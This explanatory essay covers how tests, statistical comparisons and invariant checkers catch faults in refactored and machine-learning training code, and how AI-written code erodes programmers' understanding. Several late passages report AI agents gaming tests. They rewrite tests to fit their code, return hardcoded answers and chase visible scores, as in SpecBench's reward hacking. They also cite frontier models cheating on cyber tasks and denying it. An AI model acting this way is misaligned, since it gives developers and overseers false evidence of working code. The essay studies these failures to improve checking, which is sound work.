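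Nearly 40% of the tests the models wrote without further guidance were ineffective. These tests ran the code, which raised the coverage figure the models had been told to improve, but checked little of its behavior. The team found them through mutation testing and removed or rewrote them. A developer then reviewed each batch.

The models then reorganized the application under these tests, which they could edit only to update names. They changed 219 files and moved most of the code out of the part that handles page addresses, whose share fell from 96% to 29%. Smolić and colleagues report that the application's visible behavior stayed the same. Their evidence is mainly that the tests passed, but even in the modules they concentrated on, the tests ran only 68% of the lines. Running the old and new versions side by side, as GitHub did with its merge code, would have been a stronger check.

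### Preserving behavior without understanding it

All these measurements show that tests catch most of the mistakes in some settings and that a substantial number get through. They cover only what programs do, so they don't show whether whoever made the change could have predicted its effects. Rope preserved behavior in 153 of 217 cases by following rules, without understanding the library. A person who understands a program well can also break it with a typing error.

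The *DIFUZZI* experiment comes closer to measuring understanding-why. Dristi and Dwyer gave three language models pairs of programs that solved the same problem and asked how similar their behavior was. If a model answered that two programs behaved differently, it had to supply inputs that would produce different outputs. Finding such inputs requires knowing how a difference in the code affects the behavior, which is the kind of knowledge Ben had of the weather-station program.

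For programs written independently, Qwen 2.5 Coder detected 51% of the pairs that differed, but only 11% of the inputs it supplied to show a difference produced different outputs. Kimi K2.5 detected 82%, and 86% of its inputs worked. Qwen's low success rate may be partly due to pairs it wrongly reported as different, for which no input could have worked. Even so, its verdicts alone would have greatly overstated its ability to identify how programs differed. Researchers could test people and agents that refactor code in the same way, by having them predict, before running any tests, which inputs a faulty edit would affect.

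Thillen and his colleagues also tested whether agents could choose the right refactoring, by repeating their tasks with only a few words about the area to improve. GPT-5.2's score, which combined passing the tests with making the same changes as the original programmers, fell from 69.6% to 7.9%. A project can be improved in many ways, so a low score doesn't mean the other changes were bad. But in some cases the researchers examined, agents fixed a misspelled name and ignored the larger problem, or added a workaround to avoid updating hundreds of import statements, the lines that load code from other files. Such changes resemble the additions group B proposed in Naur's compiler example.

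Refactoring can destroy knowledge even when it preserves behavior. Peitek and his colleagues found that GPT-5.1 consistently removed comments unless asked to pay attention to them. Some comments only repeat the code, and a few are wrong, but others explain why a strange line is there or which bug it fixed. If Carla had left a note about the faulty sensor in the weather-station program, a model could have deleted the note and every characterization test would still have passed.

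## Testing machine-learning code when runs vary and faults stay silent

Unlike most of the programs in those measurements, programs that train AI models often give different outputs for the same input, so a mistake can look like ordinary variation between runs. An AI model contains many numbers called weights. The training program usually starts with random weights, tries the model on a batch of examples, and calculates a loss, which measures how wrong the answers were. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process thousands or millions of times. If a programmer stored the final weights as a golden master, the test would often fail on the next run even if nobody had changed the code.

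### Why two runs of the same code differ

Some of the variation is deliberate. Training programs use random numbers to choose the starting weights and shuffle the examples. A programmer can remove this variation by fixing the random seed.

Rounding is harder to control. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so a sum can depend on how the program groups it. With ordinary 64-bit numbers:

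```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6
```

Most large models train on GPUs, chips that do thousands of calculations at once. When a GPU adds up a long list, it may add the partial sums in whatever order they become ready. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, gives this varying order as the typical cause of nondeterminism in training. The way the numbers are grouped can also change with the batch size or the number of GPUs.

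These differences start tiny and spread. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes an experiment that trained pairs of networks with the same seed but multiplied one weight in one network of each pair by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test examples on average, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) had already found that moving one weight to the next number the computer can represent has a similar effect. So fixing the seed may remove very little of the variation if the rounding still changes. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), for example, reruns of the same program with the same seed differed in loss by up to about 0.02.

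In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made training fully deterministic, so that two runs differed only by a small change they made to the weights. Changing one weight at the start reliably made the runs diverge. The same change had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. A test that resumes from a partly trained model should therefore be less noisy than one that starts from scratch, but it skips the code that sets the starting weights.

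### A model that trained, only worse

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a silent fault in machine-learning code. The company was training SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights, on 384 GPUs. For two days the logs showed no sign of a problem. But after about 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the model was scoring worse than its predecessor had at the same stage, even though the predecessor had only 1.7 billion weights and had been trained on a worse mix of data. SmolLM3's loss was still falling and its scores were still rising, but more slowly than the engineers expected.

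SmolLM3 didn't fit in one GPU's memory, so the program split its layers' weights between two. Each GPU chose its share of the starting weights at random, but both used the same seed. The two shares were therefore correlated, and the model learned less efficiently. The engineers gave each GPU its own seed and started again:

```python
# before
set_random_seed(seed)

# after (tp_rank is the GPU's number, 0 or 1)
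set_random_seed(seed + tp_rank)
```

The engineers had run many shorter experiments beforehand, but they had split their 3-billion-weight test models between GPUs too. Comparing those models with each other could not reveal a fault they shared. A characterization test of the starting weights would have recorded the faulty values as the expected ones.

To find the cause, Hugging Face trained a 1.7-billion-weight model twice with the same setup, except that only one run split the weights between GPUs. The split version consistently had a higher loss, so the engineers compared the weights and found the shared seed. Anyone who understood why the two shares of the weights had to start out different could have checked the seeds in seconds before training began. The engineers learned this from the experiment, after the whole cluster had spent two days training a model they had to abandon.

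### Bitwise reproducible runs

The strictest test of training code requires every bit of the result to match that of an earlier run. This is possible if programmers fix the seeds and use operations that always add numbers in the same order. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, has a deterministic mode that reports an error if an operation has no deterministic version. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), PyTorch's guarantee covers only one release on one platform, so a routine upgrade can make the test fail.

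Fixing the order of addition can also slow the program down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that one early set of reproducible operations for running a trained language model cut its speed by about 61.5%, and that another team later reduced the loss to about 34%. The developers of *DeepSeek-V4* built reproducible operations for both training and use, and report very little slowdown. Image generators can still produce different images from the same seed, depending on which other requests are in the batch, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that no evaluated fix was known.

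Inconsistent rounding can itself be a fault. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers and then learns from their scores. Often one program generates the answers on several GPUs and another, which divides the work differently, does the training. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain that the two programs round differently and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, which can degrade training or make it collapse. They made both programs add numbers in the same order, so that the probabilities match exactly.

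Once runs are reproducible, an ordinary golden master works again for edits that don't change the arithmetic, such as moving code into a new method. The instability of training helps, because a small numerical mistake early in the run will probably change the final weights. But the test also fails if someone regroups a sum to make it faster, even though that is a valid refactoring.

If a programmer doesn't understand the edit well enough to know whether regrouping could explain the difference, they can repeat a short comparison with higher-precision numbers. Going from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers makes rounding errors about 500 million times smaller but doesn't shrink the error caused by a missing term in a sum. Some of the fastest GPU code works only with low-precision numbers, so this check isn't always possible.

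### One step on a fixed batch

A looser test gives both versions the same weights and the same batch, runs a single training step, and allows small differences. The hard part is deciding how small. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, describe a tool that measures the tolerance instead of asking a programmer to guess it. It compares a program that spreads training over many GPUs with a simpler single-GPU version that people trust:

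1. Run one training step of the trusted version and save the intermediate results.
2. Run it again after changing the input by about the size of a rounding error, and see how far each result moves.
3. Run the same step on many GPUs, and flag any result that differs by much more than that.

The tool measures the difference between two tables of numbers, A and B, as ‖A − B‖/‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of A's entries. For the two bugs the researchers plotted, the errors were around 100 times the basic rounding error, while the errors of correct programs stayed close to it.

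To locate a bug, TTrace then replaces the input to every part of the model, so an error in one part cannot affect the next. This is close to an ideal intervention in Woodward's sense, and a programmer can do it without understanding the parts.

TTrace caught 11 known bugs in Megatron-LM, a training framework that several large companies use, and found three new ones. It found one of the known bugs in 54 seconds, while training had to run for over 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, before that bug threw the loss off by 3%.

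This is strong evidence for checking intermediate results, but checking a single step misses any fault that begins later in the training run. TTrace also needs a trusted version to compare with, and it gives both versions the same starting weights, so a similar check of SmolLM3 would have hidden the seed fault.

### Relations that should hold whatever the answer

Even without a trusted version, people sometimes know how one output should relate to another. *Property Testing for Ocean Models. Can We Specify It?* (2025) points out that modelers have no oracle for checking whether a simulated ocean is correct. The developers of one such model, MOM6, therefore label the terms in their code with physical units and check that the units are consistent. This check would catch code that adds a speed to a distance, even if nobody knew what the total should be.

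Training code has similar relations. If a batch is too large for a GPU's memory, a programmer can process half at a time and combine the results, which should give the same loss as processing it whole, apart from rounding. Suppose the first half has 10 words with a total loss of 20, and the second has 30 words with a total loss of 30. The average loss per word is 50/40 = 1.25. A program that averages each half and then averages the two results gets (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. The model would still train, but words in short texts would have too much influence on it.

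A characterization test would record the 1.5. A test of the relation fails even on the old code, so it can find faults that were there from the start. But programmers have to know whether the relation should hold. Some models use batch normalization, which adjusts each example according to the others in its batch, so splitting a batch legitimately changes their results.

Several tools collect checks of this sort. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) describes TheDeepChecker, which looks for common mistakes in training programs by checking, during training, the properties that each mistake violates. *torchtest2* (2026) lets programmers run a set of sanity checks on a PyTorch model with one call. Both tools check only properties that somebody has already thought of.

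### Rules learned from working programs

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, a tool that finds such properties by observing working programs. These properties, called training invariants, are rules that should hold throughout training.

The main example is BLOOM-176B, a large language model that trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. Its training program split the big layers among GPUs but kept full copies of some small ones, which should have stayed identical. Because of a bug in the DeepSpeed library, only the first GPU limited the size of updates to these small layers, and the copies drifted apart. Loss and accuracy looked normal, and nobody noticed for ten days. SmolLM3 had the opposite fault, in which parts that should have been different were too similar. A checker therefore has to distinguish the parts that should match.

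TrainCheck works this out as follows:

1. It runs a few example programs and logs their calls to library functions, along with changes to the model and to the optimizer, which is the code that adjusts the weights.
2. It looks for patterns that fit five templates, such as two values that are always equal or a function call that always triggers a particular event.
3. For each pattern, it collects the cases where the pattern held and the cases where it didn't, and looks for a condition that separates them.
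4. If it finds no such condition, it drops the pattern. It can then check the remaining rules while other programs train.

For BLOOM, the candidate rule was that weights on different GPUs should be equal. In the example program, this rule failed 38 times for every time it held, so a tool that kept only the most common patterns would have discarded it. But it held for layers labeled as not split by the program, so TrainCheck made that label the condition for applying the rule. When the researchers reproduced the bug, it began on the second training step and TrainCheck reported it on the third.

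The researchers reproduced 20 silent errors. TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each within one step of the error's first effect, while three methods that monitor loss and accuracy for odd patterns together caught only two. In one of the 18, which resembled SmolLM3's fault, several data-loading processes shared a seed and fetched the same examples. TrainCheck also helped find six new bugs. The researchers selected the 20 errors as violations of correctness, which suits their tool, and left out badly chosen settings, which also make models worse without an error message.

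Learned rules can include accidental details of the examples. On one of the new bugs, TrainCheck raised 100 alarms, 48 of them irrelevant. Some of those came from a rule that a particular setting must be 0.5, learned only because the example program used that value. A characterization test can pin accidental behavior in the same way. The other 52 alarms were useful, and many showed that the optimizer wasn't updating the model. The researchers then inspected the program and found that the user had given the optimizer an outdated set of weights. TrainCheck had narrowed the search, but explaining the alarms required knowing how the optimizer gets its weights.

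TrainCheck cannot inspect code that PyTorch has compiled to run faster. This compiler can introduce silent faults, which are the subject of *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026). TrainCheck also stores only a short fingerprint of each table of numbers, so it can detect whether two tables are equal but not how much they differ.

### How many runs a comparison needs

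If none of these tests applies, a team can train each version several times with different seeds and compare the averages. Let d be the difference between the averages, divided by the standard deviation between runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the team needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

runs of each version. Suppose a model's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points.

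| Shift in accuracy | d | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 0.25 | 251 |
| 0.1 points | 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 points | 1 | 16 |
| 0.4 points | 2 | 4 |

The formula assumes the team already knows the standard deviation. If the team has to estimate it from the same runs, the 4 in the last row becomes about 6.

For a small model that trains in ten minutes, 126 runs take less than a day. SmolLM3 took nearly a month, so 126 runs on the same cluster would take about ten years. Using the same seeds for both versions normally makes a comparison more precise, but it won't help much if the edit makes the runs diverge, which changing a single weight can do.

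Researchers often use far fewer runs. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) used three seeds for each version, which is fairly typical. By the same formula, that many runs can reliably detect only a shift of at least about 2.3 standard deviations. Even one run can be enough if the effect is large. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), about language models as tutors, reports a single run for each condition and notes that small differences could be noise. But noise is very unlikely to explain its main finding, that the models failed in 100% of cases.

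Even if 63 runs of each version have the same average accuracy, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 0.07 points in either direction.

Someone who understands why the code works can often compare two versions with far fewer runs. Suppose an edit affects only how the model learns rare words. Overall accuracy might shift by half a standard deviation, while accuracy on rare words shifts by two. A programmer who could predict this would need 4 runs of each version instead of 63. Without that knowledge, the team could make a few trial runs to see which measurement shifts most, then test that measurement on new runs.

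### How climate modelers test a chaotic program

Climate modelers have faced the same problem for decades. The Community Earth System Model (CESM) has more than 2.5 million lines of code, and moving it to a new computer changes the rounding, which changes the simulated weather. Developers used to run the old and new versions for a simulated 400 years or so and have climate scientists compare them. Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015), in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, introduced a statistical test to replace this. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, explain the current version:

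1. Run the accepted version many times, changing the starting temperatures by around 10⁻¹⁴ each time. Stop after nine time steps, which cover 4.5 simulated hours.
2. Average each output, such as rainfall, over the whole globe.
3. Combine related outputs into a smaller set of uncorrelated measures, and record how much each one normally varies.
4. Run the new version three times. It fails if at least three measures fall outside their normal range in at least two of the runs.

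The third step can catch strange combinations of individually normal values, such as heavy rain without clouds. The rule in the fourth step allows for the few measures, out of dozens, that will look odd by chance.

The modelers also save a lot of work by running the accepted version once and reusing the results in many later tests. A team with 500 stored training runs of its old code could do something similar. It would then need only about 34 runs of the new version, instead of 63, to detect a shift of half a standard deviation.

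Averaging over the globe can hide a change that moves heat from one place to another. This happened when researchers applied the method to an ocean model, and *HECT* (2020) proposes an alternative that keeps more detail. Price-Broncucia and colleagues reply that averaging has caused no such trouble in years of use with CESM's atmosphere.

A failed test also doesn't show which line caused the difference, and *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) treats finding it as a separate and difficult problem. Someone who understood the model might guess the cause. Otherwise the team could undo half of its edits, run the test again, and keep halving the set of edits that could be responsible. If one of 100 separate edits is responsible, this takes seven rounds at three very short runs each, or 21 runs in total.

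*Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes a similar test of the NICAM climate model, which an AI agent converted from Fortran to C++. The agent checked its work with tests of individual components and short runs. The researchers then compared groups of 10-day simulations from the two versions. They did this separately from the agent's work so that the agent could not keep adjusting the code until it passed the comparison.

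### When the change is supposed to alter the result

The climate test has a more basic limit, which Price-Broncucia and colleagues acknowledge. It can show that two versions differ, but not which one is correct. This matters little when someone moves a program to a new computer. But people usually change training code to get a better model. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) points out that climate modelers similarly add new physical processes that should change the answers.

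Unlike most new features, a change to training code may leave no behavior unchanged to compare with the old version. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model's weights, makes nearly every weight differ after the first step.

A better score doesn't prove that the new code is correct. Suppose a new training method would raise accuracy by 1 point, but a mistake in the code lowers it by 0.4 points. The team would measure a gain of 0.6 points. Another thousand runs would make that measurement more precise but wouldn't reveal the mistake.

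Somebody would have to predict the full gain to notice the missing 0.4. Hugging Face's engineers discovered the seed fault because they had made a rough prediction of this kind, that a bigger model with better data would beat its predecessor. Few people could predict a gain to within half a point, though, so most would miss smaller faults.

Experiments can replace some of this foresight. A programmer who adds a new term to the loss can multiply it by zero and check that the old results come back bit for bit. A match shows that the edit did nothing else. The programmer can then check the program's value for the term against a hand calculation on two or three examples. Someone else could write a slow, simple version of the new method from its description, and a tool like TTrace could compare one step of each version. These checks would not show that the method is a good idea, but they could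 find the mistake that caused the 0.4-point drop.

### From a small run to a large one

Teams usually test training code on small models for short periods because larger, longer tests are too expensive. Such tests missed another problem with SmolLM3, whose training speed started to drop sharply within hours after training began. The program that supplied the data was building an index that grew with the planned number of steps. The drops were small when 32,000 steps were planned, but the real run was planned for about 3 million.

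An engineer who knew how the program built its index could have predicted this. Hugging Face found it by experiment, reproducing the drops on a single computer and then changing only the number of planned steps. The same method could have found the problem before the launch, because a short run can use a long run's settings. The engineers could also have used a small model to test the effect of splitting weights between GPUs, as they eventually did.

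Some effects appear only in long runs. If a fault occurs once in a million steps on average, a test of 10,000 steps has about a 1% chance of showing it, while a run of 3 million steps has a 95% chance.

Rules about how a program works are more likely to hold at a larger scale than rules about speed or loss. TrainCheck learned the rule that would have caught BLOOM's bug from a model with 70 million weights on two GPUs. That rule, that identical copies should stay identical, applies to a model of any size. But the small run has to use the same features as the large one. One of the 20 errors involved models that send each piece of text to a few specialized parts, and only 1 of the 15 DeepSpeed example programs trained such a model. Without that program, TrainCheck would have learned no rule that the error broke.

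## AI-written code in use: reliance on tests and loss of understanding

A small team at StrongDM, which sells access-management and security software, has deliberately stopped reading its programs, whereas Hugging Face's engineers read their training program to find out what had gone wrong with it. Under the StrongDM team's rules, published in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), people must not write or review code. They write specifications and describe how customers will use the software, and coding agents do the rest.

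StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the resulting code to the weights of an AI model. Nobody examines the code's internals, and the team judges its correctness only by how it behaves. This goes much further than Feathers, who wanted tests so that people could edit code more safely.

### Scenarios, satisfaction and copied services

The team began with ordinary tests, but its agents took shortcuts. For example, a function that always returns "true" passes any test that expects "true". McCarthy adds that an agent can also rewrite a test to match the code if the two are stored together.

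The team therefore uses scenarios, which describe a customer doing something from start to finish. It often keeps them outside the codebase, so that agents can't write code to fit them. A language model then judges the results, and the team calculates a satisfaction score:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs observed

If 970 of 1,000 runs would satisfy the user, the score is 97%. The team prefers a fraction to a pass or fail because much of its software contains AI agents, whose behavior varies.

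StrongDM's software also works with outside services, which limit how many requests a tester can send. The team had agents build working copies of six services, including Slack and Google Docs, and can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the copies. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, explains that the agents wrote the copies from the services' public documentation. The team aimed to make each copy fully compatible with the popular public libraries that other programs use to reach the service.

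These copies do the same job as the substitutes Feathers uses at a seam, but they imitate far more. They also need checking, because a copy based on the documentation may lack undocumented behavior that, by Hyrum's law, some customers rely on. The team could send a small sample of requests to both the copy and the real service and compare the answers, much as GitHub compared its two merge programs.

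### Objections to the software factory

Willison visited the team in October 2025 and was largely impressed. He compares the hidden scenarios to an outside team of testers, which is expensive but very effective. But he writes that security software is the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code. He also worries about the cost, because McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month.

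A satisfaction score is especially poorly suited to measuring security. Suppose an employee asks for access to one folder and the software opens the payroll folder as well. The employee got what they asked for, so a judge considering only their satisfaction would count the run as a success. Somebody has to think of people whom the software should refuse and include them in the scenarios.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of AI writes the code and judges it, so the judge may miss the same faults as the writer. Suppose the writer makes a serious mistake in 10% of programs and the judge overlooks 10% of serious mistakes. If the two failures are unrelated, 1% of programs will contain an unnoticed serious mistake, but if the judge overlooks exactly what the writer misunderstands, 10% will, and running more scenarios won't help.

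The essay also points out that customers can't do much with a satisfaction score because nobody has defined what score is sufficient, and that it is unclear who would be liable for a failure. The most serious problem it raises is that when such software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it.

McCarthy's account gives no satisfaction scores, fault counts or security record, and no later report of results seems to exist. The team's demonstrations show that agents can build working software this way, but we can't tell how often it fails.

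The comparison with model weights supports StrongDM's case in one way, because people usually improve an AI model by training it further, without understanding or editing individual weights. StrongDM's agents could similarly rewrite a program from its specification whenever it needs to change. The team has released one program, Attractor, as three text files describing it, which users can give to their own coding agents. But as Osmani (2026) argues in *Comprehension Debt*, two engineers who follow the same specification will produce programs with many observable differences. A rewrite can therefore change any behavior that the specification and scenarios don't cover, including behavior that customers rely on.

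### Comprehension debt

Many programmers, including Osmani, worry about comprehension debt. *The real problem with AI coding* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2025) credits Jason Gorman with coining the term, while another account credits Arvid Kahl. Storey (2026), a professor of software engineering, calls much the same thing "cognitive debt". She connects it to Naur's view that a program is a theory in its programmers' minds.

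Storey describes a student team that, by week seven or eight of a course, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when she questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. The project's decline resembles that of Naur's compiler, except that it took weeks and the original programmers were still there. Storey doesn't describe the team's tests, and good ones might at least have shown the students what each change broke.

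Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) acknowledges that no one person has ever needed to understand a whole system, but a team needs enough shared understanding to make changes safely. She thinks AI lets the gap in that understanding grow faster and makes it harder to notice.

Osmani values tests but argues that nobody can write one for behavior they haven't thought of, such as an item turning transparent when a user drags it. Characterization tests partly overcome this limit. A stored picture of the screen during a drag would reveal the change even if nobody had thought about transparency. But somebody would have had to record a drag, and a new feature has no earlier picture to compare with. Osmani also describes an agent that changes a program's behavior and then updates hundreds of tests to match. The tests all pass, but a person still has to decide whether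 each update was right.

Developer surveys have mostly measured use and trust. TechRadar's *The rise of “comprehension debt” in the age of AI coding*, by the chief technology officer of the programming site Stack Overflow, reports that 84% of developers in the site's survey use AI tools or plan to, and that 75.3% don't fully trust the answers. According to *A Term Getting Named in Real Time*, the share of developers who trust the accuracy of AI output fell from 40% in 2024 to 29% in 2025. These figures don't measure how well developers understand their code. A programmer who distrusts AI may read its code more carefully and understand it better.

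Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, used 621 diaries by 207 students to study this loss of understanding. Some students accepted code without understanding how it worked or skipped checking it, but others used AI to help them understand. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) concludes that how often people use AI is a poor measure of their comprehension debt.

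The best measurement so far comes from *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026). The experiment tested people on code they had just produced with AI, which Borg and his colleagues did not do. Each of 35 participants wrote one short Java method alone and another with an AI chat. The experimenter then put small faults into both, and the participants tried to find them. On average, they found 11% more faults in the code they had written alone and finished the search 20% faster. People who relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

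The average gap is fairly small, possibly because the methods were short, the participants had just finished them, and they had to put the chat's code into the program themselves. A coding agent leaves people with less to do. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built websites. When asked to recall their code and explain its purpose, students who had used a coding agent did substantially worse than those who had used a chatbot.

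### Asking a model to explain the code

People may not need to understand code beforehand if a model can explain and repair it when needed. Some teams already work this way. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one developer describes asking an AI to fix a bug in code that people can't understand, then running regression tests. The study's 53.9% effectiveness rating for this approach is based on practitioners' opinions, not a count of successful repairs.

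Few studies seem to have directly measured how often a model's explanations of code are accurate. The closest evidence is Dristi and Dwyer's experiment with pairs of programs, in which the inputs one model chose usually revealed a difference between the two programs, while another model's rarely did. A team therefore can't assume that the model it uses will explain code well.

Models may be less reliable when describing their own actions. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). An agent's explanation of why it wrote a line of code is also an account of its own actions, so it may be unreliable too.

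A programmer can test an explanation of how code works by checking its predictions about edits. If a model predicts that deleting the weather station's zero check would lower the output for Ana's file by 2.0 degrees, the programmer can delete the line and run the code on that file. If a model makes 60 predictions about randomly chosen edits and all are correct, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 5% on its error rate for edits of that kind.

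Ana can't test the reason for a design choice this way. If a model attributes the zeros to a faulty sensor, she still needs Carla or a written record to confirm it.

### Reasons, scores and accidents

AI-written code can have a better record of its purpose than most old code. If Carla had asked an agent to ignore zeros "because the sensor sends them when it loses power", and the team had kept her prompt, Ana could read the reason. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) uses "intent debt" to mean the loss of recorded goals and reasons, which both people and AI systems need when they work on the code.

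A prompt records only what the person asked for, though. Carla wanted the zeros ignored, but the agent decided whether to drop them or replace them with the previous reading. If the agent's log includes a reason for that decision, the reason is a useful clue, but somebody should still test any claim in it about how the program behaves.

Some lines are in the code only because an agent tried a change and a score improved. Others have no purpose at all, such as a setting the agent changed in the same edit as a useful one, or code left over from an abandoned attempt. Looking for a design reason in either case is a waste of time. Chesterton's argument relies on the builder almost certainly having had a reason, which is much less likely when a program tries hundreds of edits and keeps whatever scores well. For a line kept because of its score, a programmer should ask whether the line still improves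 the score.

### An agent that edits training code

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a system called autoresearch, in which an agent edits the code that trains a small language model. Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes, according to Garry's List. The system then measures the model's loss on text held back from training and keeps the edit if the loss is lower than before.

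*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes an agent that worked on 630 lines of code and ran 700 experiments in two days. It found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. A chart from the project shows 83 experiments, 15 of which produced improvements that were kept. The reasons for two of these edits differ considerably.

In one change, the agent halved the batch from 524,000 tokens to 262,000, with the note "more steps". This is a design reason of a sort, since a smaller batch takes less time and the program can adjust the weights about twice as often within the five-minute limit. But the reason depends on that limit, and the change may not help someone who trains a model for a week.

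The note is also only a hypothesis, since the lower loss shows that the change helped but not why. To test it, a programmer could train with the old batch size for ten minutes, so that it completes as many steps as the new one. If the old batch size still does worse, the number of steps can't be the whole explanation.

The other edit was the last improvement on the chart. In a Hacker News discussion that simonpure started, a commenter pointed out that the agent had changed the random seed from 42 to 137. The new seed happened to give a lower loss, but it gave no benefit in another session.

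Many edits fall somewhere between these two. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) shows one from a similar experiment, in which an agent raised an optimizer setting from 0.95 to 0.97. The optimizer estimates the typical size of recent corrections, and this change extends the estimate from roughly the last 20 steps to the last 33. A programmer can learn what the number does, but there may be no reason why it is 0.97 and not 0.96.

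### How many improvements are luck?

Suppose none of the agent's edits had any effect, and each run's loss was a random draw from the same range. The second run would beat the first half the time, and the third would be the best of three a third of the time. Over 83 runs, the expected number of apparent improvements would be

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/83 ≈ 4

Over 700 runs it would be about 6. The agent kept far more than this in both cases, so it almost certainly found some real improvements. But these totals don't show which ones were real.

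Selecting changes by their scores also exaggerates the gains. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied AI models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored better. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were real improvements, depending on the setup. When the models chose versions using the same 16 questions each time, their final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than their accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These models edited instructions, not training code, but any system that keeps the best of many noisy scores will tend to overstate its progress. Karpathy's test of the 20 changes together on a larger model is reassuring because the agent had not used that model to select them.

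An apparent improvement can also come from a mistake in the comparison. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) includes a case based on a problem report from the autoresearch project. A classifier labeled 86 of 120 validation examples correctly, and a new version labeled 90. The gain came from leaked validation data, after an edit added an extra pool of training examples. With a review step, the agent rejected the new version, which a test requiring only a higher score would have accepted.

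### What the next programmer needs

Suppose a programmer inherits Karpathy's 20 improvements and wants to train a bigger model for longer. Recovering the agent's reason for each one would be less useful than measuring what each one does now. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, describe a suitable method, which they used on an agent that tuned training scripts for spacecraft control:

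1. Measure how much the score varies between seeds.
2. Run the agent's best version again with new seeds, to see if it still beats the original by more than that variation.
3. Undo the agent's edits one at a time, to see which of them produce the gain.

For 20 edits, the third step requires 21 versions of the program. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs of each version, by the formula for comparing training runs. That makes 336 runs, or 28 hours if each run lasts five minutes.

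Removing edits one at a time can miss those that do the same job, because removing either one may make no difference while removing both loses the gain. The results also apply only to the small model and the short time limit. The programmer therefore needs a record of the original conditions and should retest the edits most likely to depend on them. Someone who understands why a smaller batch helped would know to retest that edit first.

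The programmer should also look for things the score didn't measure. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes an agent that cut an image classifier's training time from 26.4 seconds to 25.1, partly by skipping most of the intermediate accuracy checks, which were used only for logging. That was sensible given its goal, but Hugging Face's engineers noticed from intermediate scores that SmolLM3 was learning too slowly, so anyone using this code for a long run would want the checks back.

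### When the agent can see or edit the tests

Tests are useful because bad changes usually fail them. Suppose a share b of all changes are bad, and the tests pass every good change but only a share m of the bad ones. Among the changes that pass, the share that are bad is

bm / (1 − b + bm)

In Dristi and Dwyer's refactoring experiment, the tests cut the share of bad changes from about 26% to 7%. If the models had been able to make every bad version pass, m would have been 100%, the share would have stayed at 26%, and a passing result would have given the programmer no evidence that a change was safe.

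An agent can raise m by editing a test, or by writing code that recognizes the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. In training code, it could change how the program reports its own loss. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents* warns about this, though it found no edits to the sensitive scoring files in the two projects it examined. An agent that isn't trying to cheat may also raise m by fixing only what the tests check.

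*SpecBench* (2026) measures the combined effect. Its agents can see tests that try each feature of a program separately, but not a second set that uses the features together. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the code. The researchers call the gap reward hacking, meaning that an agent pursues the score instead of the goal behind it. Some of it may come from ordinary mistakes, since features that work separately often fail together. Either way, someone who saw only the visible results would have been too confident in the code.

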